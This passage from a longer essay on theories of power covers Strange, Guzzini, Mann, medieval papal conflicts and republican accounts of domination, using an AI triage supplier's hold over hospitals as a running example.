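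These cases make it plausible that the structures depend on one another, but they don't show how. Haggart and Germain report Carla Norrlöf's criticism that Strange never gives a convincing account of this interaction. They give the knowledge structure more weight and trace its effects through the other three. That may suit an economy built on data and software, but it abandons Strange's refusal to privilege any one structure.

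### Trade and the bargains behind it

Strange called trade, aid, energy and international transport secondary structures because the four primary structures shape them. Gwynn uses trade as an example. Cold War alliances restricted what Americans could buy from the Soviet bloc. Manufacturers looked for wider markets because their products soon went out of date. The availability of credit affected who could buy, and new technology changed what there was to sell.

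Strange therefore doubted that any general theory could explain who trades what with whom. One model predicts that a country with plenty of capital will export goods that take a lot of capital to make. She cited research which found that the United States, where capital was cheap and labour scarce, exported goods that needed less capital per worker than its imports did. The finding counts against the model, though it doesn't by itself support her four structures. She also regarded the rules of international trade as little more than the rules of powerful states, and Gwynn reports that other scholars criticised her for disregarding international institutions.

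Strange recommended applying the theory to a particular case by looking for the key bargains and asking which of them could change. Many of these bargains are tacit, as at Wimbledon, where the British tennis association sets the ticket prices, chooses the rules for selecting players and keeps some seats for its members. If it kept too many seats or excluded too many good players, the public would lose interest, so it can decide how things are done only within limits that spectators will accept. A software supplier faces similar limits, which are wider when its customers have no alternative.

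### Had the United States lost its power?

Strange developed her theory of structural power in an argument about American decline. In the 1970s and 1980s, many scholars believed that the United States had lost its hegemony, or dominant position in the world economy, and that this explained why the world economy had become so unstable. They relied on hegemonic stability theory, according to which a dominant state provides things that benefit all countries, such as stable money and open markets, and provides less of them as it weakens.

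Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, explains Strange's objection to this argument. Even if a weaker hegemon provides less order, a decline in order doesn't prove that the hegemon has become weaker, because it may instead have become less willing to provide order. Strange thought the United States could still supply much of what the world economy needed but no longer wanted to.

To tell whether the United States was unable or unwilling to act, Strange looked at the four structures. *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987) concludes that the country dominated all four. In Haggart and Germain's summary, the American government seemed to be getting its way less often in direct dealings, but American regulators, ideas and companies still defined the markets in which everyone else operated. Oil-exporting countries had briefly taken control of oil prices, which seemed to count against her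 conclusion. Strange replied that the oil companies had never entirely set prices and mainly sought profit, in which American companies still led.

The dollar is an example of how this power works. Suppose a Brazilian airline borrows $100 million at an interest rate that follows American rates. At 8%, it pays $8 million a year in interest. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then raises rates by four percentage points to slow inflation at home, and the airline's annual interest rises to $12 million. No American has threatened the airline, and the officials who raised the rate may never have heard of it. The airline could borrow in another currency, but if its aircraft and fuel suppliers want dollars, it would still have to buy dollars and risk their becoming more expensive.

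Most governments need foreign money in reserve to pay for imports or support their own currencies. The American government does not, because it borrows in a currency that its own central bank issues. The United States did hold some foreign currency, but Strange says this was only because it was convenient and less risky when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted to slow a fall in the dollar, as in 1986–87. Her argument depends on whether other countries still have to use dollars. That can remain true while the dollar loses value, so a falling dollar is not in itself evidence of American decline.

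Later events gave her some support. A chapter in *Susan Strange and the Future of Global Political Economy* (2016) revisits her argument in light of the 2008 financial crisis. The United States acted as lender of last resort to other countries, supplying money when nobody else would, and there was no dollar crisis. Critics who expected American financial power to be gone by then have to explain this. But the episode mainly concerns finance and is little evidence about the other three structures.

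Strange's statistics were less impressive. She wrote that American service industries would hold half or more of the world market, citing Ronald Shelp's *Beyond Industrialization*. But Shelp's tables put the American share of world "invisible" trade (trade in services and other things that are not physical goods) at 19.7% in 1978, and falling. When Helen Milner and Jack Snyder objected that her evidence left the argument unproved, Strange replied in 1988 that the evidence to prove it existed in principle but would be too difficult to collect.

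That is not a satisfactory answer. If the United States gets what it wants, Strange can point to its power, and if the world economy becomes disorderly, she can say that the United States didn't care to prevent it. Wolfinger made a similar complaint about hidden power in American cities. A fair test would look at cases where the American government clearly wanted a particular outcome and tried to bring it about, and check whether it succeeded.

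Strange's argument also had a moral purpose. A government that has lost its power can't be blamed for failing to use it, and she suspected that Americans liked the story of decline because it was, as a summary of *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* puts it, a convenient denial of responsibility for their effect on other countries.

### From states to companies

In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), Strange argued that authority had moved from states to markets and firms. She had always attributed American structural power to both the government and the companies that depended on it, but by 1996 she was giving the companies more of the credit. Her definition of power in the book, which Gwynn quotes, refers to people who can affect outcomes so that "their preferences take precedence over the preferences of others", and it does not mention states.

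Strange saw changing technology as one of the main causes of states' loss of authority, and noticed that large companies already kept what amounted to embassies in Brussels and Washington. She thought that in some areas states had given up authority that nobody else had taken over, and called the result "ungovernance". Benjamin Cohen, writing about finance, prefers "leaderless diffusion" because he thinks authority there has spread among many actors and informal norms.

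Thirty years later, Lucía Bosoer's *Between retreat and return* (2026) finds that Strange was right about companies but that states show no clear sign of retreat. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 65% of the world cloud computing market in 2024, which lets them shape the conditions under which others develop AI. Denmark began treating the technology industry as a diplomatic counterpart in 2017, when it appointed an ambassador to it. As evidence against a retreat of states, Bosoer points to wars over territory and to the many governments that demand "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the digital systems their countries depend on.

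Governments demand sovereignty over their digital systems because they have found that they lack control of them, as Bosoer recognises, so the demands show that states want to resist but give little indication of whether they can. She also notes that the American government is one of the few not making such demands, presumably because most of the companies are American. The state may therefore have retreated in some countries and not in others. This fits Strange's 1988 position that American power was always partly corporate better than it fits a general retreat of the state.

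### Whose power is it when nobody planned the result?

Guzzini accepts that scholars like Strange had noticed something real, but argues that they were using "structural power" for three different things.

Indirect institutional power means getting one's way by changing the rules or institutions within which people bargain. Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, called it meta-power. His example is poorer countries trying to change international institutions to improve their position in later negotiations with rich countries. A software supplier would be using this power if it persuaded a standards committee to adopt the supplier's format for hospital records. People use this power with a goal in mind, so it fits easily into theories that define power by intention.

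Unintended power comes from actions whose effects on others the actor did not aim at. Guzzini illustrates this with an image from the political scientist Pierre Hassner, of grass that gets trampled whether the elephants above it are making love or war. After German reunification, inflation rose in Germany, and the Bundesbank, the German central bank, raised interest rates to control it. The higher rates helped set off a speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira in September 1992. Central banks soon judged the attack too costly to resist because so much money was crossing borders. The Bundesbank thus harmed Britain and Italy while dealing with a domestic problem.

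Theorists who require power to be intentional have to treat what happened to Britain as bad luck. Guzzini finds this one-sided because it looks at power only from the position of those who hold it. It also excuses them too easily, since the Bundesbank could have decided differently. He turns to Morriss, who treats power as a capacity to affect others, which someone can have without knowing it. On this view, anyone working out what a powerful neighbour might do to them has to take that capacity into account. Most of the structural power Strange describes is either of this kind or of Krasner's.

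Impersonal effects have no particular actor behind them. A politician may compare a foreign dictator to Hitler and warn against another Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The comparison helps the politician, but the public meaning of "Munich" comes from decades of use by many people rather than from any one politician. Markets can have similar effects when their ordinary routines keep favouring those already in a good position.

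Guzzini thinks it is a mistake to call such effects the power of whoever gains from them. He takes up an older objection, the "benefit fallacy". A free rider gains from a system without contributing to it but remains subject to it, so it would be odd to call him powerful because he gains. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, describes the advantages of a good social position as "systematic luck". Guzzini rejects this too, because it ignores how everyone, including the losers, maintains those positions through daily habits. He proposes to reserve "power" for what agents can do, and to use "governance" for the effects of shared practices that no particular agent produces. A full analysis needs both, since governance may put an agent in a strong position. The Bundesbank's decision, for example, mattered abroad because of the system in which it was made.

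### Does an AI company "have" structural power?

Two thousand hospitals might buy the same company's triage model without coordinating, each because its new nurses have already learned to use it elsewhere. After five years, laboratories and insurers might all send their data in that company's format, even though the company never planned this or lobbied for it.

On Guzzini's terms, whether the company has power over the hospitals depends on what it can do now, not on the history. If it could announce a new format and the hospitals would have to adopt it, it has structural power, even if it acquired that power by accident. If the hospitals and insurers would ignore the announcement, and the company would have to keep supporting the old format like everyone else, then it profits from an arrangement that also binds it, and "governance" is the better word. A small firm that sells extra features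 for the same format is an even clearer case of governance, because its income depends on the arrangement and a change in the format could ruin it.

Now suppose the company retires an old version of the model to save money. Hospitals have to test their triage again, and patients wait longer while they do. The company didn't intend this, but it exercised power because it could have kept the old version running. Guzzini holds that being able to affect an outcome is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, so blame has to be judged case by case. By Lukes's test for drug companies, the AI company is harder to excuse if it could have found out how the change would affect patients.

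Anyone who claims that an AI company has structural power should be able to name something the company could do, or stop doing, that would change other people's options. A large profit is not enough. The distinction between power and governance also affects the remedy. A regulator can restrict how a company uses its power, but if the effect comes from governance, replacing the company with a rival might leave hospitals just as dependent on the same format.

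The line between the two can move depending on who acts. A company that cannot change the format alone might be able to do so with two competitors, and a government might be able to when no company could. Guzzini himself calls his choice of words conventional, so whether somebody could have changed the result matters more than the label.

Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall, by contrast, use the word "power" for all of these cases in *Power in International Politics* (2005) and distinguish four types. Compulsory power is direct control over another party, as when an executive threatens to shut off a hospital's triage. Institutional power is indirect control through rules and institutions, which covers the record format and most of Strange's examples. Structural power, in their sense, works through a direct relationship that makes the parties what they are. Master and slave are an example,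 since neither position exists without the other. Productive power works more diffusely, through the knowledge and language that create social categories. A hospital that learns to sort patients into "reliable" and "unreliable" would be subject to productive power.

Their "structural power" is thus much narrower than Strange's. Their scheme has the advantage of including effects that no particular actor produces, and it suits a researcher who wants to understand how a whole system treats its patients. Guzzini's is more useful to a hospital administrator who wants to know whether contacting someone at the company could help.

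## Can economic or ideological power rule without an army?

Strange conceded that military force decides in the last resort, but she took most of her cases from a century in which every major state already had a large army. *The sources of social power*, by the sociologist Michael Mann, starts in prehistory. Its first volume (1986) ends in 1760, and three later volumes continue to the present. Mann explains the turning points in this history by four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political (IEMP). Because he treats military power as only one of the four, his history is a good place to look for people who ruled without an army.

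### Why Mann separates armies from states

Ideological power comes from organising meaning, norms and ritual, as a church does. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume material goods. In Mann's 1986 definition, military power is the organisation of physical force as concentrated coercion. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, and he thinks only states have it.

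The sociologist G. William Domhoff explains in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that Mann chose these four sources of power, rather than other things people want, such as love or fame, because of the organisations people can build on them, however strongly they desire what each provides. A starving crowd wants food badly, but it has little economic power unless somebody organises it.

Most theorists treat military power as part of state power. Mann separates the two, and Domhoff lists his historical reasons. The first states had little or no military capability, and most later ones did not control all the armed men in their territory. Some armies conquered land without a state directing them. Even an army that officially serves a state usually has its own organisation, which its officers can use to overthrow the government.

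In a new preface in 2012, Mann redefined military power as "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". He had decided that "coercion" was too broad, because an employer who threatens to dismiss workers also coerces them, as does a bishop who frightens his priests into silence. So a party without military power, such as the supplier that threatens to shut off a hospital's triage, may still coerce people.

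Some critics reject Mann's separation of political from military power. The historian Perry Anderson objected that a state has no distinctive power of its own, only a mixture of force and belief. Mann answers that one could say the same of landlords and capitalists. He adds that a state, once it exists, confines much of people's lives within its borders, and that the other three sources of power can't account for this. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi identified states with lethal force and terror. Mann replies that most states rarely kill to enforce their laws, and that states which turn violent usually do so in stages, from riot police to warning shots to soldiers. He admits that political and military power merged under the Nazis and Stalin.

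Mann's answer to Poggi is only partly convincing. People may pay a fine because they know what comes at the end of those stages, even if they never see it. Mann's distinction is still worth keeping, because if governing is violent by definition, nobody can ask whether a ruler governs without violence.

### Power without orders

Mann also describes power with three pairs of terms, one of which is collective and distributive power. Ralph Schroeder explains in his *Introduction* to a book of critical essays on Mann that collective power is what people gain over nature or outsiders by cooperating. Distributive power is what one person has over another. When farmers dig an irrigation canal together, they gain collective power over the river, and the official who decides whose field gets water first gains distributive power over the farmers.

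The university teaching notes *Types of power* summarise the other two pairs. Extensive power organises many people over long distances for limited cooperation, as in the Roman tax system. Intensive power organises people tightly and secures their strong commitment, as in a strict monastery. Authoritative power works through commands that people consciously obey, as in an army. Diffused power spreads through a population without a centre, as in a market.

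Diffused power comes closest in Mann's model to rule without command, and it includes much of what Strange called structural power. Suppose that cheap grain arrives by rail and the price of wheat falls by a third. Farmers on poor soil stop growing wheat, their labourers leave for the towns, and the village school closes. Nobody ordered this, and the villagers may think of the price much as they think of the weather. A king who wanted to empty the village would have needed officials and probably soldiers.

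But a market can govern people without anyone having power over them. By Guzzini's test, somebody has power over the villagers only if that person could have changed what happened to them. Such people are easier to find where diffused and authoritative power are combined. The teaching notes *Sources of power* describe economic power as partly diffused, through markets, and partly authoritative, as inside a modern corporation. The AI supplier that retires an old model uses both kinds, since it commands only its own engineers but hospitals everywhere have to adjust.

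Mann agrees with the French sociologist Émile Durkheim that every effective market needs shared norms to regulate it. Modern states supply most of these norms through law, and in medieval Europe the Church supplied many of them. A hospital pays its software bill partly because a court would make it pay. So a company that seems to rule purely through the market still relies on someone else, usually a state with police, to enforce its contracts.

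### What a state can do and how far it can reach

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. His example is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and get her wish, provided the person is at hand. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. A government that deducts income tax from wages before workers receive them has a great deal of infrastructural power, and Mann says no state could do this before about 1850.

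Combining the two gives four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Egypt and Rome | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen. Despotic power can even reduce infrastructural power. Mann thinks the Nazi and Soviet states probably lost some infrastructural power by being so despotic, since neither mobilised its people in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

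States extended their reach with techniques such as writing, coinage, standard weights and faster transport, but Mann finds virtually no technique that necessarily belongs to states. Scribes at Mesopotamian temple storehouses developed writing to keep accounts, and at first only the bureaucracy used it. After the alphabet simplified writing, traders, village priests and small trading cities adopted it, which helped them rival the empires.

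AI looks like another technique of this kind, which churches, companies, armies and governments can all use. But frontier models require data centres, while a trader could write with just an alphabet and some parchment, so the owners of these models may keep control of them for longer.

Mann devised the term "infrastructural power" for states, but it describes an AI supplier rather well. A supplier that changes the triage ranking in two thousand hospitals overnight carries out a decision faster than most health ministries could. If its contracts let it do so without consulting anyone, it also has something like despotic power, though only over triage. Mann sees a similar limit to the power of General Motors. In his view, the company controlled how its cars were assembled and some of the prospects of its workers and customers, but did not rule the territory around Detroit. He thinks neither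 General Motors nor the Catholic Church could do a state's job without changing how it was organised.

Some economic organisations acquired soldiers and began to govern. Feudal estates acquired courts as well as soldiers, and Mann calls them "mini-states". The British East India Company, a trading firm, raised a private army, and after its victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 it collected the taxes of Bengal. A company can therefore govern a country, though this one needed an army to do so.

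Mann argues that a complex society without a state could rest only on force, exchange or custom, and that none is enough in the long run. Force alone soon loses its effect, bargaining over everything takes too much effort, and custom doesn't cover new situations. A complex society needs enforceable rules that people normally take for granted. On this view, no market, church or army could govern it alone.

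### Which source leads?

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, thought that economic power was decisive in the end. Mann began his project by asking whether any source of power is decisive, and by 2012 his answer was "probably" no. He prefers to say which sources led in particular periods. Ideological power was important in ancient Mesopotamia and Greece, where it gave separate city-states a common civilisation, and again in medieval Europe. In his *Introduction* (2013) to his second volume (first published in 1993), Mann argues that economic and military power led in the eighteenth century, with capitalism providing mainly diffused power and new ways of organising armies providing mainly authoritative power. In Schroeder's summary, political power became more important after about 1820 because the state was central to settling relations between classes.

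The sources of power also work at different speeds. Mann describes economic power as the most embedded in everyday life and says it works gradually and persistently. Ideological power emerges suddenly and erratically, and military power is sudden, occasional and violent. An AI supplier's hold on hospitals could therefore grow for years without any single event drawing attention to it.

Social scientists who look for general laws complain that Mann doesn't test hypotheses. Mann replies that the only propositions true of all societies are banalities, and that he offers a model to remind researchers to consider all four sources of power. The complaint has some merit, because few cases will contradict a model whose ranking of the sources can change from century to century. Mann's model is more useful as a checklist than for predicting which source will prevail.

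### Turning money into armies

Domhoff compares power to energy because people can turn one kind into another. Wealth can buy political influence, a religious movement can raise an army, and generals can take over a government. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but power, unlike energy, has no common unit of measurement, as Dahl found when he tried to compare a teacher's power with that of the police. This makes it hard to say how much power remains after people convert it.

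In the later Middle Ages, European merchants lent kings money to raise larger armies because they wanted protection from bandits and petty rulers, and later new markets. They got much of what they wanted, but the armies took their orders from the king. A king could also use force against his lenders. Philip IV of France owed money to the Knights Templar, a religious order that also acted as bankers, and in 1307 his officers arrested its members across the country.

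Mann gives a general reason why conversion is incomplete. Groups that set up a state have to give resources to a permanent central staff, because only such a staff can respond quickly. That staff deals with many groups and can play them off against each other, so its founders find it hard to control. General Motors might keep watch on a government it had propped up, but could not easily take its place.

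Armies also have trouble converting their power. Mann distinguishes the small area where soldiers can control daily life from the much larger one where they can only punish open defiance. Britain's 1982 expedition to the Falkland Islands defeated Argentina and discredited its regime, but Mann thought it could not give the islands a political future.

An AI company that sells a targeting system to an army gains revenue and perhaps some influence, but the army keeps the weapons. The company's position would be stronger if it could switch the system off remotely. Medieval lenders had no comparable way to disable a troop of knights.

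### Canossa and Anagni

The medieval papacy is a hard test of whether ideological power can rule without an army, because popes claimed authority over kings but had few soldiers of their own. In 1076, during a quarrel with Pope Gregory VII over who should appoint bishops, the German king Henry IV and many of his bishops declared that Gregory was no longer pope. Gregory excommunicated Henry, which excluded him from the sacraments, and released his subjects from their oaths of loyalty. German princes who already opposed Henry then said they would stop recognizing him as king unless he obtained absolution within a year of his excommunication. Henry crossed the Alps and, in January 1077, waited as a penitent for three days outside the castle of Canossa until Gregory absolved him.

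Gregory had coerced a king without sending soldiers into Germany. But the threat was serious largely because of the princes, who had soldiers and wanted a lawful reason to use them. Belief mattered to the princes as well, since they had sworn their oaths before God and needed someone with the authority to cancel those oaths. It is also unclear who gained more at Canossa. Henry went home with his absolution and kept his crown, although some princes elected a rival king anyway.

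In 1080 Gregory excommunicated Henry again. This comes close to a controlled comparison, because the pope, the king and the penalty were the same. The second excommunication achieved much less. Gregory had by then taken a side in a German civil war, more bishops supported Henry, and the rival king died of battle wounds that October. Henry named his own pope, and his troops entered Rome in 1084. Gregory held out in a fortress until his Norman allies rescued him. They also sacked the city, which turned the Romans against him, so he left with the Normans and died in exile the next year.

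Soldiers could drive out a pope more easily than they could replace his authority. Henry IV wanted a pope to crown him emperor and had to use one he had named himself. In 1111 his son Henry V took Pope Paschal II prisoner and made him concede the right to invest bishops, but a Church council rejected the concession a year later. In 1122 Henry V gave up investing bishops with the ring and staff, the symbols of their spiritual office, though he kept influence over their elections and lands.

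Philip IV of France did better. When Boniface VIII forbade him to tax the clergy without papal consent in 1296, Philip banned the export of money and precious metals. This cut off the pope's income from France, and Boniface gave way without fighting. After a second quarrel, in September 1303, Boniface was preparing to excommunicate Philip when the king's agent Guillaume de Nogaret and some of the pope's Italian enemies took armed men to Anagni and seized Boniface. The townspeople freed him after about three days, but he died a month later. No ruler punished Philip, and Pope Clement V later cleared him of blame.

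Philip had prepared public opinion as well as soldiers, calling an assembly of nobles, clergy and townsmen in 1302 that took his side against the pope. He also had more officials and a better claim on his subjects' loyalty than Henry IV had. In Mann's terms, the French state had gained infrastructural power, so a papal sentence was less likely to turn armed men against their king.

These events suggest that ideological power could humble a king when people with weapons were willing to act on it, but could not protect a pope when they weren't. Gregory had little army of his own at Canossa, but other people's armies still mattered. Henry V's failed bargain of 1111 also counts against the view that force always wins, since he held the pope captive and still could not make the Church accept the terms he had extracted. All this evidence comes from one institution, which always had some land, money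 and allies of its own.

Mann is more interested in the Church's everyday influence than in these confrontations. He argues that belonging to Christendom gave lords, towns and merchants enough shared norms to compete without a war of all against all. He even thinks that a Christendom "with more teeth" might have stifled the competition. This is perhaps a better example of ideological power working without an army, because no ruler had to be made to submit. But it did not replace violence lower down the hierarchy, where, as Domhoff notes, feudal lords dominated the peasants with their own military forces while religion helped to justify the arrangement.

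### Are there really four sources?

According to Schroeder, Mann's treatment of ideological power has attracted the strongest criticism. Some critics say that Mann gives ideology too small a role, or makes it too rational and neglects the emotional commitments it involves. Mann accepts part of this, but says his treatment is uneven because ideology's influence on history is uneven. Schroeder adds that ideas need an organisation to carry them. On Mann's account, the French Revolution had a limited effect abroad because its networks could not take its message very far and because France lost the war in 1815. Anyone who claims that AI will change what people believe should likewise be able to say which products reach which people.

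Mann suspects that Weber would have found four types too limiting, while Anderson's objection implies that three would be enough. Domhoff (2012) defends four, arguing that people form organisations for a great many purposes but that only four kinds do much to generate power over a society.

When Mann's four sources of power are applied to AI, the main gap is technical knowledge. Strange grouped it with beliefs in a separate structure. Mann's ideological power is mostly about meaning and norms, so the design of an advanced chip fits poorly there. The design could count as economic power because a company owns it, but armies and governments depend on it too. It is probably better to treat such knowledge as a technique that strengthens all four sources, as writing did, and to ask separately who controls it.

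### Two ways of applying the model to AI

Some writers on AI risk use the four sources to map how AI could concentrate power. They place automation that shifts income from workers to owners under economic power, drones that replace soldiers under military power, and systems that persuade better than people do under ideological power. They expect all three to lead to political power, because the owners of these technologies could use them to capture the state, and because rulers would need fewer people to cooperate with them.

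This classification is useful because it separates dangers that need different remedies. A tax on capital, for instance, would do little about drones. But it makes political power mostly a product of the other three sources, whereas Mann thinks states have an independent basis of power in their central staff and territory. The same writers accept that a powerful official may be neither rich nor famous, which suggests that one kind of power doesn't easily convert into another. Anyone who expects the sources to converge has to explain why AI would make converting them easier than it was for the merchants who lent to kings.

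*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) departs further from Mann. It cites him, along with Barnett and Duvall, for a list of five "modalities" of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power concerns what people accept as fact, and narrative power concerns how they interpret it. At the hospital, deciding which patients count as urgent would be epistemic power, and persuading the nurses that the ranking is fair would be narrative power. This distinction improves on Mann's single ideological source and partly fills the gap over technical knowledge.

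The physical modality is less clear. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use it to cover armies, control of critical infrastructure and companies' logistics systems. They list the police under both authoritative and physical power, which is defensible because police rely on consent as well as force. But anyone who wants to know whether a company could rule without force has to distinguish switching off a data centre from shooting someone. Mann's 2012 definition makes this distinction, while the five-modality scheme counts both as physical power.

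More broadly, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, besides people, states and enterprises. They count something as an actor if others have to adjust to its operations, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They say this describes how the systems function and does not make them persons. Markets don't qualify, because nobody can trace a market's results to one identifiable decision-maker. The model keeps markets as channels through which actors use economic power, but it does not easily account for diffused power that no actor directs, such as the fall in the price of wheat.

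The examples given by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also make AI look less like an actor. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had lowered the exam grades of pupils from disadvantaged schools. Amazon and the government were able to withdraw these systems, so by Guzzini's test the power belonged to them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say that AI's legitimacy comes from the people and institutions that use it. A system that its owners could no longer withdraw would be a stronger candidate for an actor. While owners can still withdraw a system, treating it as the actor makes it easier for the supplier to avoid the responsibility that Lukes wanted to assign.

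## When does power without force become domination?

Lukes held companies responsible for harm they could have foreseen. Republican philosophers, who take their name from ancient Rome, also object to power that nobody has used. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave eats well, nobody beats him, and he mostly does as he pleases. On the liberal view that Isaiah Berlin made famous, freedom is the absence of interference, so the slave is free while his master leaves him alone. Philip Pettit, who did most to revive the republican view in the 1990s, thinks the slave is unfree the whole time because his master could interfere whenever he liked.

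### Why a kind master is still a master

Pettit holds, roughly, that A dominates B to the extent that A can interfere arbitrarily in some of B's choices, a definition Dorothea Gädeke quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020). The ability has to be ready for use, so a villain who has left his gun at home doesn't yet dominate anyone in the park. A supplier that can close an API connection in minutes easily meets this requirement.

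Everything a slave does, whether going to market or staying at home, depends on his master's permission. Similarly, the hospital whose supplier may leave at thirty days' notice can run triage through the winter only if the supplier doesn't object. Pettit's informal test is whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. An administrator who softens a public report on triage errors in case the supplier reads it fails that test, even though the supplier never asked for a change.

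Some critics think Pettit gives too much weight to the mere ability to interfere. Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination, partly because almost any carer is able to hurt the person in their care. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to beat only black children. It seems odd to say he dominates the white children just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) also gives Victoria Costa's reply to Friedman, which is that if domination requires actual interference, a violent husband does not dominate a wife who keeps him calm by flattering him.

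I think Costa's reply is decisive against Friedman, since the wife flatters her husband because of his power. It is weaker against Shapiro, because the white children are safer, and a theory based only on what the bully could do can't explain why the black children have more to complain about. Republicans can answer that the black children suffer other wrongs, but then domination is only part of what is wrong with being in someone's power.

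### Lovett's three conditions

Frank Lovett, another republican, defines domination by conditions that an outsider can check. In a 2010 book, he argued that A dominates B only if B depends on their relationship, A has more power in it than B, and A's power is arbitrary.

The situation of the hospital with the thirty-day clause meets all three conditions. The hospital would need two years to leave. The supplier could shut off triage next month, while the hospital could only stop paying, as one of two thousand customers. Nobody could make the supplier justify a cut-off. The neighbouring hospital is equally dependent and just as small a customer, but a judge could review the supplier's decision. The arbitrariness condition is therefore largely unmet, and the supplier dominates that hospital much less.

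Lovett no longer holds that domination requires unequal power. Andreas Schmidt persuaded him with the case of two equally fast gunslingers in a lawless place. Each could kill the other at will, and being able to shoot back doesn't make either of them safe. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers are at each other's mercy but do not dominate each other, because the complaint against masters and tyrants was always about unequal status. This dispute would matter for two states that could each disable the other's data centres, but it hardly affects a hospital whose supplier has two thousand customers, because their power is already unequal.

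Pettit and Lovett also disagree about what makes power arbitrary. For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it control it. In 2010, Lovett required only reliable rules that everyone knows. He imagined a privileged group that lets independent judges write down and enforce its privileges, because the rules will still favour it. The other groups still have no say, but they can predict what will happen to them, and Lovett thought this reduced their domination. He accepted that even apartheid might have stopped being domination, though not oppression, if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules.

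Suppose a supplier announces that it will cut off any hospital that publishes its error rates, and an independent arbitrator applies the rule exactly. This is hard to call arbitrary on Lovett's 2010 account. Pettit's account gives the better answer, that it is arbitrary, because the hospitals had no part in making the rule and cannot challenge it. Still, the rule is better for hospitals than having to guess what will get them cut off, since they can now publish everything else without fear.

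Pettit's standard is hard to meet, though, because no single citizen controls a modern state. If the standard requires only that each citizen have a fair share of control, the definition depends on a moral judgement that Pettit wanted to keep out of it. The definition of uncontrolled power used here is closer to his than to Lovett's, because it depends on whether the holder has to answer to the people affected. Neither philosopher would accept the supplier's promise to behave well as a safeguard, since the supplier could break it.

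### How dependent is the hospital?

Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offers a way to measure dependence. For Emerson, an American sociologist, B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A can provide, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. The cost of using the alternatives counts too. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

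P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson did not specify exactly how to combine what B wants with what B can get elsewhere. For an organisation that can put a value on its options, the simplest way is to subtract the value of the best alternative from the value of staying.

In an example with invented numbers, the hospital group is worth 100 a year with its current AI supplier, 92 if it moves to a rival, and 40 with no AI.

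| | With the supplier | Best alternative | Most the supplier can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival exists | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| No rival exists | 100 | 40 | 60 |

While there is a rival, the supplier can raise its price or impose conditions that cost the group up to 8 a year, because beyond that the group does better by leaving. If the rival closes, that limit rises to 60, although the supplier's software is no better and the group needs it no more than before. Suppose the supplier demands patient records, and handing them over would cost the group 20 a year in lawsuits and lost trust. The group would refuse while the rival exists and agree after it closes.

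The figure of 8 assumes that the group can move without a break in service, but moving takes two years and the supplier only has to give thirty days' notice. If the supplier cut it off suddenly, the group would be at 40 instead of 100 for almost two years, a loss of nearly 120, before it could reach 92. A supplier that knows this can demand far more than 8. The neighbouring hospital is much closer to the figure in the table because its supplier has to keep the system running until a replacement is ready.

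Suppliers depend on their customers too. If losing the group would cost the supplier 1 a year, the supplier has what Emerson calls a "power advantage" of 7 with a rival in the market and 59 without one.

Emerson thought such imbalances were unstable, because using the advantage gives the weaker side a reason to change the relationship. He derived exactly four ways of restoring balance. The group could need the supplier less. For example, if it kept enough records clerks to be worth 70 without AI, the supplier's power would fall from 60 to 30. It could help a rival start up. It could make the supplier want its business more, perhaps by becoming a customer whose approval persuades other hospitals to buy. Or it could join with other hospitals so the supplier can't replace one customer with another.

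He distinguished all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. If the administrators come to regard handing over patient records as normal, they will feel better about the demand, but the group will be just as dependent as before.

### Does a cheap exit end domination?

Lovett's earlier work suggests that being able to leave can prevent domination. A worker who can easily find an equally good job probably isn't dependent enough for the boss to dominate him. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) explains that Niko Kolodny, a critic of the republicans, also counts the possibility of escape among the "tempering factors" that make a hierarchy less objectionable. This is plausible for small purchases. Few people would say a baker dominates customers who can go to another bakery across the street.

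However, an exit cost of 8 is more than the cost of crossing the street, and the supplier can take up to that much from the group without having to answer for it. It also matters who controls the exit. If the supplier could buy the rival, or change its record format so that the rival's software couldn't read it, it could reduce the group's best alternative from 92 to 40 whenever it chose. The group's exit cost would then stay low only while the supplier allowed it, just as the slave is treated well only while the master allows it.

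If a competition authority would block the purchase and the law required an open format, the exit would be much more secure and little domination would remain. So a small exit cost limits what a supplier can take today, but it nearly ends domination only if the supplier can't raise that cost at will.

### The only spring in the oasis

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and leading defender of free markets, thought that sellers who insist on their own price don't normally coerce anyone. A famous painter can charge whatever he likes for a portrait. But Hayek made an exception for the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, and then the other springs dry up. To survive, they now have to do whatever the owner demands. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion, though the owner needs no weapon. In Emerson's terms, the settlers' best alternative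 has fallen to almost nothing.

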